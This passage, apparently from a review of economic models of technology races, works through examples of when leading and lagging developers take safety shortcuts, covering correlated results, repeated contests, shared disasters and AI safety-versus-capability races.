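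The leader stops copying altogether only when the penalty on both developers reaches about 18 percent of the prize. The laggard then gambles every time until the penalty reaches 31 percent, when it stops too. With independent results, a penalty of 5 percent was enough to keep the leader playing safe at every lead when m was 0.1.

These responses occur only if both developers work out how the penalty changes the other's behaviour. If each considered only how the penalty affected itself, both would gamble less at first. The leader would then copy less often than in equilibrium, and if the laggard noticed, it would go back to gambling.

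### A shortcut that usually works

So far, the results of a shortcut have followed a bell curve, so large gains have been as likely as equally large losses. Skipping a round of tests may instead save a little time on most occasions and cause a long delay on a few.

Suppose Alder is one step ahead, and that a step is still three weeks. The shortcut gains a developer four weeks with probability 0.9, which is enough to overtake a safe leader. With probability r = 0.1 it fails and costs 36 weeks. The average gain is zero, and the two developers' results are independent. If both shortcuts fail, both developers lose 36 weeks and Alder stays ahead. Alder's chances of winning are then:

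| | Birch plays safe | Birch takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Alder plays safe | 100% | 10% |
| Alder takes the shortcut | 90% | 91% |

The last figure is 91 percent because Birch wins only if Alder's shortcut fails and Birch's succeeds, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of the time.

Playing safe is risky for Alder here because it gains 10 points if Birch also plays safe but loses 81 if Birch gambles. If Alder gambles, Birch wins 10 percent of the time by doing its safety work and waiting for Alder to fail, but only 9 percent by gambling too. In equilibrium, Alder gambles 99 percent of the time and Birch 11 percent. For other failure rates r, the leader gambles with probability (1 − r)/(1 − r + r²) and the laggard with probability r/(1 − r + r²).

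This is the reverse of the usual pattern that Tsetlin and colleagues describe. A comparison with two other shortcuts shows that the shape of the distribution of results causes the reversal. All three shortcuts have an average gain of zero and a standard deviation of 12 weeks, with independent results and a three-week lead for Alder.

| Result of the shortcut | Chance of overtaking a safe leader | Leader gambles | Laggard gambles | Leader wins |
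|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually works: gains 4 weeks (90%) or loses 36 (10%) | 90% | 99% | 11% | 90% |
| Bell curve | 40% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Rarely works: gains 36 weeks (10%) or loses 4 (90%) | 10% | 11% | 99% | 90% |

The outcome of a contest for one prize depends on how often a shortcut changes who is in front, which can't be determined from the mean and standard deviation alone. If the shortcut's payoff follows a bell curve with no mean advantage, a laggard that gambles against a safe leader always has less than an even chance of winning. With the shortcut that usually works, the safe leader is more likely to lose than to win.

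Independent shortcuts can also produce the same result most of the time. If two shortcuts each succeed 90 percent of the time, both succeed 81 percent of the time and both fail 1 percent, so their results match 82 percent of the time. Alder can therefore protect its lead by copying Birch even at ρ = 0. Raising the correlation to 1 makes little difference. Alder then gambles 90 percent of the time and Birch 10 percent.

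The turning point at one half is therefore specific to the bell curve. The leader's reason for copying is more general, because it depends on how often the two results match. In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov study contests where people choose how hard to work, and find that the effect of adding competitors on effort also depends on the shape of the distribution of luck. The effect can change when extreme results are common.

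Even if each developer's result follows a bell curve, the way the two results are linked can change the correlation at which gambling becomes the leader's better choice. Suppose Alder and Birch do not know whether their training methods are fundamentally the same. With probability w they are, and the results will be identical. Otherwise the results will be unrelated, so the outcome correlation equals w. When both gamble, Alder is certain to win in the first case and wins 64 percent of the time in the second. With a three-week lead and m = 0, copying a gambling Birch is better than playing safe once w is above 0.15, well below one half. With a six-week lead, w would have to be above 0.34. A modest chance that the two methods are the same can therefore be enough to make gambling the better choice for the leader.

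## Races that last many rounds

Suppose the customer renews the contract every quarter with whichever developer is ahead, instead of awarding it once in December. Alder and Birch choose a strategy each quarter, and the results determine the lead at the start of the next. Alder now has to consider its chance of keeping the current contract and also weigh what a longer lead would earn later against what a shorter one would cost.

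### Why a leader dislikes movement in the gap

Suppose the gap changes in steps of three weeks, with a 12.5 percent chance each quarter of widening by one step and the same chance of narrowing by one. The developer that is ahead gets all of the quarter's business, and the two split it equally when they are level. Each quarter counts for 10 percent less than the one before. A developer's *value* is the share of the business it can expect, averaged over all future quarters with those weights. The values below, like the other worked figures in this section, are original calculations from the models' assumptions.

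| Position | Value |
|---|---|
| Two steps behind | 8% |
| One step behind | 20% |
| Level | 50% |
| One step ahead | 80% |
| Two steps ahead | 92% |

When Alder is one step ahead, gaining another step would add 12 points to its value, while losing a step would subtract 30. A random step that is equally likely to go either way therefore lowers Alder's value on average. It raises Birch's, because Birch would gain 30 points by drawing level and lose only 12 by falling another step behind. In mathematical terms, the leader's value is concave and the laggard's is convex.

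In his 2000 paper, Cabral shows where this shape comes from. Let v(n) be the value of being n steps ahead, p(n) the payoff in the current quarter, δ the weight of the next quarter relative to this one, and q the chance that the gap moves one step in a given direction. Then

v(n) − ½[v(n − 1) + v(n + 1)] = (1 − δ)/(2qδ) × [p(n) − v(n)].

The left-hand side is what a developer would lose on average if the gap moved by one step at random. It is positive whenever the current payoff is higher than the value. Cabral writes that for a leader "things can only get worse." When Alder is one step ahead, for example, it earns 100 percent of the business now but can expect only 80 percent in the long run, so it would lose about 9 points on average from a random move.

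### Choosing between research paths

In Cabral's model, developers have fixed research budgets and cannot choose how much risk to take. Each quarter, each developer chooses between two research paths, as the superconductor laboratories chose between two materials, and moves forward one step if the chosen path succeeds. Developers on the same path succeed or fail together, so the gap between them can change only when they are on different paths, where their results are independent.

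The leader again tries to choose the same path as the laggard, while the laggard tries to choose a different one, so when the two paths are equally promising, each developer picks each path half the time. They are therefore on different paths in half of the quarters. If each path works 50 percent of the time, this gives the 12.5 percent chances in the example.

Now suppose one path is slightly better. Only the leader, Alder, takes it more often. If Birch still chose each path half the time, Alder would always take the better one, and Birch could then avoid Alder by taking the other. To leave Alder with no clear best choice, Birch has to take the better path less than half the time. Alder has to take it more than half the time, because otherwise Birch would choose it for its higher success rate.

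The next table shows the equilibrium when the worse path works 50 percent of the time. The last column gives the chance that a laggard one step behind ever catches up in a race that never ends.

| Success rate of the better path | Leader takes it | Laggard takes it | Average growth of the lead per quarter | Laggard ever draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None | 100% |
| 55% | 61% | 39% | 0.2 days | 92% |
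| 60% | 72% | 28% | 0.9 days | 75% |
| 70% | 86% | 14% | 3.0 days | 45% |

The laggard gives up some speed for a chance to differ from the leader, so the lead grows on average, which economists call *increasing dominance*. Earlier explanations relied on the two firms earning more in total when one was far ahead, which gave the leader a reason to work harder. Cabral rules out this cause by keeping the total payoff and each firm's effort constant.

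When the two paths are close in quality, the effect is small. At success rates of 55 and 50 percent, the lead grows by less than a day a year, and Birch will very probably catch up eventually. If it does, both developers take the better path from then on and stay level, because neither has a lead to protect or recover.

### When the lead does not grow

Cabral proves his main result only for paths of nearly equal promise. He adds that if one path is much better, both developers take it. Whether they do depends on how much the laggard loses by falling further behind. With success rates of 60 and 50 percent, a laggard that takes the worse path while the leader takes the better one has a 20 percent chance of gaining a step and a 30 percent chance of losing one. Taking the worse path is worthwhile for the laggard only if a step gained is worth more than 1.5 times as much as a step lost. In the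 example it is worth 2.7 times as much, because Birch earns nothing this quarter whether it is one step behind or five. If Birch also lost some customers with each extra step behind, it might do better to follow Alder.

The main result also requires the leader to be far enough ahead that it already earns the highest possible payoff. With a shorter lead, the effect can reverse. Suppose the leader gets 55 percent of the business when it is one step ahead, 70 percent when it is two ahead and all of it when it is three ahead, and that neither developer cares much about the future. If Alder is one step ahead, it would gain 15 percentage points from another step and lose only 5 if Birch drew level. Alder then wants the gap to change and Birch wants it to stay the same, so Alder takes the worse path more often and the lead shrinks on average.

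Cabral also shows that the lead can grow from any starting length if each extra step ahead adds less than the last and the developers are impatient. The same can happen if they are very patient and the leader always earns more than half of the total.

Some of his other assumptions can be relaxed. There can be more than two paths, and developers on the same path need not have identical results. But results must be more closely correlated within a path than between paths, and the correlation within each path must be the same. If results were more similar on the worse path than on the better one, the lead might shrink instead. The argument also needs exactly two developers, since a leading boat can cover one rival much more easily than several.

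The developers also have to choose simultaneously. If Alder, the leader, could see Birch's path first, it would always copy it, so the lead would never change. If Birch could see Alder's path first, Alder would always take the better path and Birch the worse one. With success rates of 60 and 50 percent, the lead would then grow by two days a quarter instead of 0.9. Alder would still prefer to see Birch's choice first, because a lead that never changes always keeps it in front. These results differ from Cabral's conjecture that the lead would be more likely to grow if the leader could see the laggard's choice first, and less likely if the laggard could see the leader's.

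### Choosing between safe and risky development

In these models, a developer changes how much the gap moves by choosing a different path from its rival. Taking a shortcut can also change this, even if the two developers' results are unrelated. In Cabral's 2003 paper, the choice is of this second kind, and the conditions under which the leader plays safe and the laggard takes risks apply to a race without an end.

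In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007), the players can adjust their choices continuously. These choices affect how much the gap varies but not which way it moves on average, so the mean advantage is zero. Each player's current payoff rises with its position but has an upper and a lower limit. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

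The limits help explain this. A developer that already earns close to the maximum has little to gain from a longer lead but could lose a great deal in a long run of bad results. The opposite is true for a developer near the minimum. Patience matters because an impatient developer considers only how its payoff changes over the next few steps. This can make even a leader want to gamble, as in the example where the leader's share went from 55 to 70 percent.

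A race with a deadline can follow the same pattern. *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) analyses a game with a fixed end time, in which the players again control how much the gap varies but not its average direction. One player tries to maximize the chance of being ahead when time runs out.

Suppose Alder and Birch can switch strategies at any moment in the race for the single December contract, again with a three-week lead, m = 0 and unrelated results. At any time, the one behind takes the shortcut and the other plays safe. The gap varies as much over the year as when they chose only once, and Alder still wins 69 percent of the time.

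But now Alder is sometimes the one that gambles. Birch has a 62 percent chance of drawing level at some point during the year, and Alder starts taking shortcuts whenever it falls behind. Alder's careful record while ahead would therefore be a poor guide to its behavior after losing the lead.

### When both gamble because the race is close

Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead. A dominant player then emerges quickly.

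Both developers can want the gap to move only if their combined payoff is higher when one is ahead than when they are level. If the total is fixed, any movement that benefits one developer hurts the other by the same amount, so at most one of them can want it. For this reason, the developers in Cabral's 2000 model could not both gamble even if the model let them choose variance.

Suppose instead that Alder and Birch each earn $30 million a quarter when they are level, because they compete on price. Once one is clearly ahead, it can charge more and earns $100 million, while the other earns $10 million from customers who want a cheaper model. A developer with an even chance of either position can expect $55 million, so both would rather break the tie, even though neither is behind or has a lead to protect.

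Developers also move apart faster when both gamble than when only one does. If the result of a shortcut has a standard deviation of six weeks over a year, two developers that start level take four years on average to move 12 weeks apart when only one gambles at a time. The average falls to two years if both gamble and their results are unrelated. A close race may therefore be riskiest at the beginning, before one developer gains a comfortable lead and returns to safe work.

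### When a laggard can drop out

In Liu's contest, unlike in these models, a developer can leave the race to save its running costs. The risky move in Liu's contest can also change a developer's average speed, so the move's mean advantage need not be zero.

Whether the leader takes the risky move depends on how much faster it is, on average, than safe progress (m). Liu calls the move's return *low* if it is no faster (m ≤ 0), *high* if it is fast enough to be worth the risk at any lead, and *medium* in between.

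Suppose the contest lasts a year on average, the prize is worth five years of running costs and the developers don't discount the future. A shortcut again has a standard deviation of six weeks over a year. In equilibrium, the laggard gambles until it leaves, and the leader behaves as follows.

| Mean advantage per year (m) | Return | Leader's strategy | Laggard drops out when behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
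| −1 | Low | Always safe | 5.4 weeks |
| −0.25 | Low | Always safe | 6.5 weeks |
| 0 | Low | Always safe | 7.0 weeks |
| 0.1 | Medium | Shortcut if ahead by 6.5 weeks or more | 7.7 weeks |
| 0.25 | Medium | Shortcut if ahead by 5.4 weeks or more | 8.7 weeks |
| 0.5 | High | Always takes the shortcut | 9.9 weeks |

Even if the shortcut sets Birch back six weeks a year on average (m = −1), Birch stays in the contest until it is more than five weeks behind. A good enough run of results would still put it in the lead, and it could then switch to safe work.

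The leader's reversal at a medium return may seem to conflict with the rule that leaders dislike movement. Liu proves that the leader's value is concave for as long as the laggard stays, so movement alone always hurts it. But the shortcut also brings extra speed. The leader gambles when

mV′ + ½V″ > 0,

where V′ is the value of a slightly longer lead and V″ measures how quickly that benefit changes. V″ is negative for a leader, so the second term is the cost of extra movement. At the point where the laggard drops out, a leader with a medium-return shortcut has a V″ of zero. A small step forward there gains almost exactly as much as a small step back would lose, so even a slight mean advantage is enough.

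When the laggard is close to leaving, the leader gambles on a safety shortcut to drive it out. This is partly counterproductive, because the laggard stays longer in the hope that the shortcut fails. With m = 0.1, the laggard leaves when it is 7.7 weeks behind, but it would leave at 7.2 weeks if leaders could only play safe.

A larger prize raises the return the leader needs before it will take a shortcut regardless of the size of its lead, because it gives up more if it loses the lead. If the prize is worth two years of running costs, the leader always takes a shortcut with m above 0.34. If the prize is worth five years of running costs, m has to be above 0.46.

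The contest's expected length has a less regular effect on the laggard. A shorter contest means less spending before someone wins, but also less time to catch up. With m = 0 and a prize worth five years of costs, the laggard drops out at 6.1 weeks if the contest lasts two years on average, 7.0 weeks if it lasts one year and 6.4 weeks if it lasts three months. A regulator or customer that shortened the race could therefore make the laggard gamble for longer or drop out sooner.

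Developers may also give up when their only choice is whether to work. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) analyses a contest in which the winner needs two breakthroughs before a deadline. The leader already has one and the chaser has none, but the leader tends to put off work. If the chaser hasn't made its first breakthrough by a certain time before the deadline, it stops trying.

If the organizer keeps the chaser's first breakthrough secret until the end instead of announcing it, the chaser never gives up sooner and may continue for longer. An announcement makes the leader start work sooner, which makes the breakthrough less valuable to the chaser.

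### Where the four models agree and differ

The two papers by Cabral, the model by Anderson and Cabral, and Liu's contest all give a laggard that is far enough behind a reason to want more movement in the gap. They also give a leader with a long enough lead a reason to want less, unless movement brings some other benefit. Three assumptions explain most of the differences:

- **Whether a shortcut changes average speed.** Liu's leader may gamble with a long lead because the shortcut can make it faster. Anderson and Cabral's leader cannot gain speed this way, so it plays safe when far ahead.
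- **Whether the laggard can leave.** Liu's leader gambles near the laggard's exit point because one good result can end the competition. In the other three models the laggard never leaves, so the leader has no exit to bring about.
- **Whether the total payoff depends on the gap.** If both developers together earn more when one is ahead, both may gamble while they are close. In Cabral's 2000 model the total is fixed, so only one of them can benefit from movement.

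The lead also changes differently over time in these models. In Cabral's 2000 model, it grows on average because the laggard takes the less promising path. In Anderson and Cabral's model, the players cannot change the average gap, but their gambles can leave one far ahead by chance.

In Liu's contest, whether the lead grows or shrinks on average depends on the shortcut's mean advantage, m, and on who takes the shortcut. When only the laggard gambles, the lead grows on average if m is negative and shrinks if m is positive. With m = 0.25, for example, the laggard gains an average of a week and a half per year. When both gamble, their average gains cancel out.

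None of the four models lets a developer that stays in the race choose how hard to work. *Two Ways to the Top* adds that choice to a race between two firms, each of which also chooses between a standard technology and a "crazy" one. A firm's effort can then change the circumstances in which its rival picks a technology. For example, a leader might work less hard to avoid pushing its rival into a desperate gamble.

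The four models also leave out any damage that one developer's failure does to the other. When Fudenberg and Koh include the risk of a disaster that harms both firms, the leader may slow down to let safety work catch up, while the laggard continues at full speed until the two are level. If safety work is too far behind, however, the leader continues racing and keeps its lead.

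## Safety failures that harm everyone

In the examples so far, a failed shortcut has harmed only the developer that took it. When a failure harms both developers, each also has a reason to care about the other's safety work. For example, a flaw in Birch's untested model could let criminals into a payment system that both companies' customers use. The worked figures below are again original calculations unless a source is named.

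### How much danger a second shortcut adds

Suppose each shortcut causes a disaster with probability r. If only Birch takes a shortcut, the chance of a disaster is r. If Alder takes one too, Alder adds to the danger only when its shortcut causes a disaster and Birch's does not.

The failure correlation, φ, determines how common those cases are. Once one shortcut has failed, the other fails with probability r + φ(1 − r). This equals r when failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Both shortcuts therefore fail with probability r² + φr(1 − r), and the chance that only Alder's fails is

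r − r² − φr(1 − r) = r(1 − r)(1 − φ).

With r = 0.1, Alder's shortcut raises the chance of a disaster from 10 to 19 percent if failures are independent, and from 10 to 14.5 percent if their correlation is φ = 0.5. At φ = 1 it adds no risk, because Alder's shortcut fails only when Birch's also fails.

For any given pair of choices, then, a higher failure correlation makes a disaster less likely because the two developers' failures more often happen together. The average number of failures stays the same, at 0.2 when both take the shortcut. The correlation therefore helps if two failures do no more harm than one. The benefit is smaller if the harm adds up, for example because each flaw exposes a different group of people.

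### Joining a reckless rival

A high failure correlation also weakens the reason for restraint. In the earlier case of a three-week lead, m = 0.25 and independent progress, Alder raises its chance of winning from 60 to 64 percent by joining Birch in the shortcut.

Suppose a disaster cancels the contract and also costs each developer D times the contract's value. If Birch takes the shortcut, Alder's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.599 − 0.1D if it plays safe and (1 − q) × 0.638 − qD if it also takes the shortcut, where q = 0.1 + 0.09(1 − φ) is the chance of a disaster when both take the shortcut.

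| Failure correlation (φ) | Chance of disaster if both take the shortcut | Alder joins Birch if D is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | Never joins |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 12.3% | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 10.9% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10% | Any value |

If failures are independent, Alder stays out even if it would lose only the contract in a disaster, because a 9-point rise in the chance that nobody gets the contract outweighs a 4-point gain in its chance of beating Birch. If failures always coincide, Alder joins no matter how bad the disaster would be, because Birch has already exposed it to all of the danger.

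If D = 2, Alder stays out until φ reaches 0.85. When it joins, the chance of a disaster jumps from 10 to 11.3 percent, then falls back towards 10 as φ approaches 1. The jump is small because Alder joins only when joining adds little danger. The two developers together are still worse off, because one of them gets the contract either way and the only change for the pair is the added danger. Gan treats this kind of harm to others, the hazard externality, separately from the contest for the prize.

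Correlation can do more damage when neither developer is ahead. Suppose d = 0, m = 0.25 and D = 2. If failures are independent, neither developer takes the shortcut, whatever the other does. Once φ is above about 0.61, each developer does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to take the shortcut or for both to avoid it. Each might then take it only because it expects the other to, although both would be better off if neither did.

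### When each developer pays for its own failures

Correlation has the opposite effect on risk-taking in *A Game of Competition for Risk*, where players choose their own probability of failure and a failure harms only the player that fails. The riskiest survivor wins a prize of 1, and any player that fails incurs a penalty, P. No pair of fixed choices is stable. A player taking much more risk than its rival would cut its risk to just above the rival's level, since it would still win if it survived, and the rival would then raise its own risk slightly above that. In equilibrium, each player picks its risk at random from a range.

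The paper gives formulas for three cases, which produce these averages when the penalty equals the prize (P = 1):

| Failures of the two players | Average probability of failure that each player chooses |
|---|---|
| Avoid each other as far as possible | 25.0% |
| Independent | 23.6% |
| Coincide as far as possible | 21.3% |

The formula for a player's payoff shows why. The more careful player wins only if it survives and its rival fails. If failures coincide as far as possible, any risk the careful player adds removes exactly those cases, so added risk lowers its payoff more. A second effect works in the other direction but is weaker on average. When failures coincide this way, a player just below its rival's risk level almost never wins, so it gains more by moving just above that level.

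The difference between independent and coinciding failures is only about two percentage points, and it depends on customers reliably picking the riskier, more attractive offer. The paper concludes that positive correlation may encourage risk in noisier markets.

When setbacks are private, Alder bears the full loss from its own failure even if Birch fails in the same week, whereas in a shared disaster, Alder's failure adds nothing to its losses once Birch has failed. A regulator therefore needs to know whether failures would be private or shared before it can tell whether a common weakness makes developers more or less careful.

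### One danger threshold for everyone

Developers' safety failures coincide most closely when the danger lies in the technology itself. During the Second World War, some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. If an American bomb could do this, so could a German one. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, considers such precision a fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

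Polborn builds a game around this situation. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, for example by letting an AI do more without supervision. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger. They also bring it closer to a danger threshold that is the same for all players but unknown to them. If any player crosses the threshold, everyone receives −1. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, which is worth π to the winner and may be worth more to one player than to another. With two players that choose looseness x₁ and x₂, the first wins with probability

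x₁^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α).

The exponent α determines how much an advantage in strength improves a player's chance of winning. At α = 0, each player wins half the time whatever it does, and at a very high α, the stronger player almost certainly wins.

The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the looser of the two choices. If Alder is stricter than Birch, Alder can loosen its restrictions to match Birch's and improve its chance of winning without making a catastrophe more likely. So in any stable outcome where neither player randomizes, both are equally strict, even if one fears a catastrophe far more than it wants to win.

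A shared level of restriction is stable only if neither player wants to go beyond it. Going beyond it brings either player the same extra danger, but a better chance of winning is worth more to the player with the higher π. If that player is willing to stay at the shared level, the other is too, so the player that values winning more determines which levels are stable.

In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. With two players, his formula for the lowest chance that can persist in equilibrium simplifies to

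απ / (4 + 2π + απ),

where π is the higher of the two values. With π = 0.1, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. The chance of one is nevertheless 6.7 percent at α = 3 and 42 percent at α = 30. If only Birch's π rises to 0.5, the chance at α = 3 goes up to 23 percent, and Alder is just as reckless as Birch although it cares no more about winning than before. Making Alder care even less would not help, as long as it still cares a little.

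The formula doesn't include the rate at which danger rises with looseness. If the technology became twice as dangerous at every level of looseness, the players would be half as loose and face the same chance of a catastrophe. The exception is a technology so benign that the danger would stay below the formula's figure even without any restrictions, in which case the players remove them all.

These are the best outcomes the players can reach. The loosest possible restrictions are also always stable, because a player that tightens its restrictions alone only loses strength. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in arguing that players in such games would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and notes that it is the only one left if they choose in turn. Developers that choose at the same time and don't trust each other have less reason to expect that outcome.

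Equal restraint also depends on the assumption that loosening restrictions requires no investment. If it did, Polborn adds, a player with much less interest in winning might stay behind the more eager one. Neither player in this game has a head start, so studying the effect of a lead requires a different model.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Armstrong and colleagues do include a lead, and they give a one-line result for teams that know one another's capabilities. *Capability*, c, is a team's ability to build the AI without giving up any safety. *Safety*, s, is the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster if that team wins. As before, the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's successful AI is worth 1 − e. *Enmity*, e, is therefore the harm from losing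 to a rival, on a scale where 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Alder's capability exceeds Birch's by Δ, and Alder chooses safety s. Birch can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would succeed with a probability of almost s − Δ. If it lets Alder win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Birch therefore leaves Alder alone if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

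Alder wants as much safety as it can have without giving Birch a reason to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/e), where Δ is Alder's lead and e is enmity. This matches the paper's formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, Alder's safety is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. If Alder chose a safety of 0.5, Birch could win with a safety of almost 0.3, which is better for Birch than the 0.25 it can expect if it lets Alder win. When Alder's safety is 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to Birch, so it gains nothing by cutting its own safety to win. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 or more would let Alder be completely safe.

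This lead is measured in units of capability, so it isn't comparable with d. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard has to give up 0.2 more safety than the leader to draw level. Progress involves no luck and Birch never wins, but Alder's only reason to cut safety is that Birch could otherwise overtake it.

The average risk is also considerable. If two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives a 42 percent chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and 67 percent when it is 1. Most of this risk comes from close races.

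### How decisive a small advantage is

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the better score wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this certainty with a probability that depends on *decisiveness*. A developer whose performance (capability minus safety) is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 69 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 4, and 88 percent at 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, their model gives the same safety level for the leader, min(1, Δ/e), and a level (1 − e) times as high for the laggard. In the example above, Birch's safety is 0.2, which makes the two scores equal, so Alder would fall behind if it added any more safety.

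When the rivals are level, a short calculation shows why decisiveness is dangerous. If a developer gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε × decisiveness/4. Winning instead of losing is worth enmity × safety. The price is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the half of all cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/2. Gain and price balance when

safety = 2/(decisiveness × enmity),

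or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With enmity at 0.5, level rivals are completely safe up to a decisiveness of 4. At 10 their safety is 0.4, and at 100 it is 0.04.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same kind of contest, with technological uncertainty, σ, in place of decisiveness. In the model, a country gains less from giving up safety when the technology is more uncertain. At the model's standard setting, if two countries are level and only one races, that country has an 82 percent chance of winning when σ is 0.1, but only 57 percent when σ is 0.5.

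Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It greatly increased its funding and later went ahead with the first test despite some physicists' fears that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in those years, which would have made the bomb more urgent anyway.

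### Knowing where the rival stands

Developers that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut safety to gain a small edge. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6.

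Secrecy and openness create danger in different situations. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, where a small sacrifice of safety could change the winner. If luck matters more, that sacrifice does less to improve a developer's chance of winning, and both developers quickly become more careful. When each developer knows only its own capability, the danger comes from developers that know they are weak and assume they are behind. They respond more slowly when luck matters more. Developers that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as developers that know only their own, as Armstrong and colleagues also found.

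The paper illustrates its model with the missile race of the 1950s, which it uses as an example of dangerous secrecy. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a wrong belief about being behind can speed up a race, but building many missiles does not in itself show that a country skipped safety work.

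*Information in risky technology races*, a summary by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, applies the argument to AI. Leading laboratories published their results and still invested in safety, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues would not predict for close rivals. The summary's explanation is that even moderate uncertainty about the path of development makes a race to the bottom a poor strategy. If so, we should expect laboratories to become less careful as the path becomes clearer, even if their rivalry is no more intense.

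The model so far assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the risk, as it would if a losing developer ran dangerous tests. Each developer then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. But when enmity is below its maximum, the weakest developers take more care, because their choices now matter even if they lose. Overall, the risk of disaster still rises the more the loser's safety affects it.

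### When a laggard cuts corners

A laggard may also wait to learn how to make the technology safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better and can therefore operate more safely. An attempt to use the technology can win the race, cause a shared disaster or not work, in which case the race continues. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

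Suppose a laggard's attempt would win 30 percent of the time, cause a disaster 11 percent of the time and otherwise change nothing. Of the attempts that end the race, 27 percent are then disasters. If the laggard expects to lose by waiting, it makes the attempt instead when enmity is above 0.27. Now suppose a state that has caught up can use the same version with a 40 percent chance of winning and only a 1 percent chance of disaster. Only about 2 percent of the attempts that end the race are then disasters.

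Catching up can therefore make a race either safer or more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that the outcome depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's basic technology works:

- **Both are high.** The laggard takes the dangerous chance while it is behind. If it draws level, it can compete with a safer version, so the danger falls.
- **Either is moderate.** The laggard waits while it is behind. If it draws level, both states start using the technology before it is completely safe, so the danger rises.
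- **Either is very low.** Both states wait until the technology is safe, and being level or apart makes no difference.

They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up and those side by side hesitate to cheat, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

A leader that fears a reckless laggard has an additional reason to hurry, because winning early ends the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. This motive exists only when a disaster would harm everyone. Stafford and colleagues also model disasters that harm only the developer responsible, and their results on catching up still hold in that case.

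They also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with enmity of 0.3, no state uses the most powerful version of its technology if each use has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, states use it when they are level, but a laggard holds back. Below 17 percent, every state uses it at every stage. A safety improvement that lowers the chance from 21 to 16 percent therefore leads states to take a risk they had been avoiding, and the total danger rises. Only much larger improvements bring it back down.

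When there is more than one equilibrium, these results describe the least dangerous one, so real rivals that fail to coordinate could end up in a more dangerous one.

### Why a longer lead helps in some models and hurts in others

A race can become dangerous because the leader gives up safety to stay ahead or the laggard does so to catch up. A longer lead puts less pressure on the leader to give up safety, but it can make the laggard more willing to do so, at least until the laggard has almost no chance of catching up.

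In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the laggard never wins, so the leader causes all the danger and a longer lead always helps. In the one by Stafford and colleagues, a capable laggard with high enmity is dangerous for as long as it is behind, so it can be safer if the gap closes. In the contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues, both forces operate at once. With enmity at 0.5, their assumptions give these chances of disaster when capabilities are public and only the winner's AI can fail:

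| Lead in capability | Decisiveness 4 | Decisiveness 10 | No luck at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 3.5% | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 15% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

When small advantages decide the race, the danger is greatest between evenly matched developers and falls as the lead grows. When luck matters more, evenly matched developers do all their safety work. If one falls behind by 0.2, it cuts its safety to 0.91 while the leader remains completely safe. The danger is highest at a lead of about 0.4. Beyond that, the laggard cuts safety further but wins so rarely that the danger falls.

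The contest between Alder and Birch follows the same pattern when the shortcut has no mean advantage, progress and failures are independent, and D = 2. If they are level, neither takes the shortcut, since it would add danger without improving either's chance of winning. If Birch is a few days behind, it takes the shortcut, and the chance of a disaster is 10 percent. If Birch is more than 4.6 weeks behind, it works safely, because its chance of winning is too small to justify the danger. Behavior changes abruptly at a lead of zero because safe work is again perfectly predictable.

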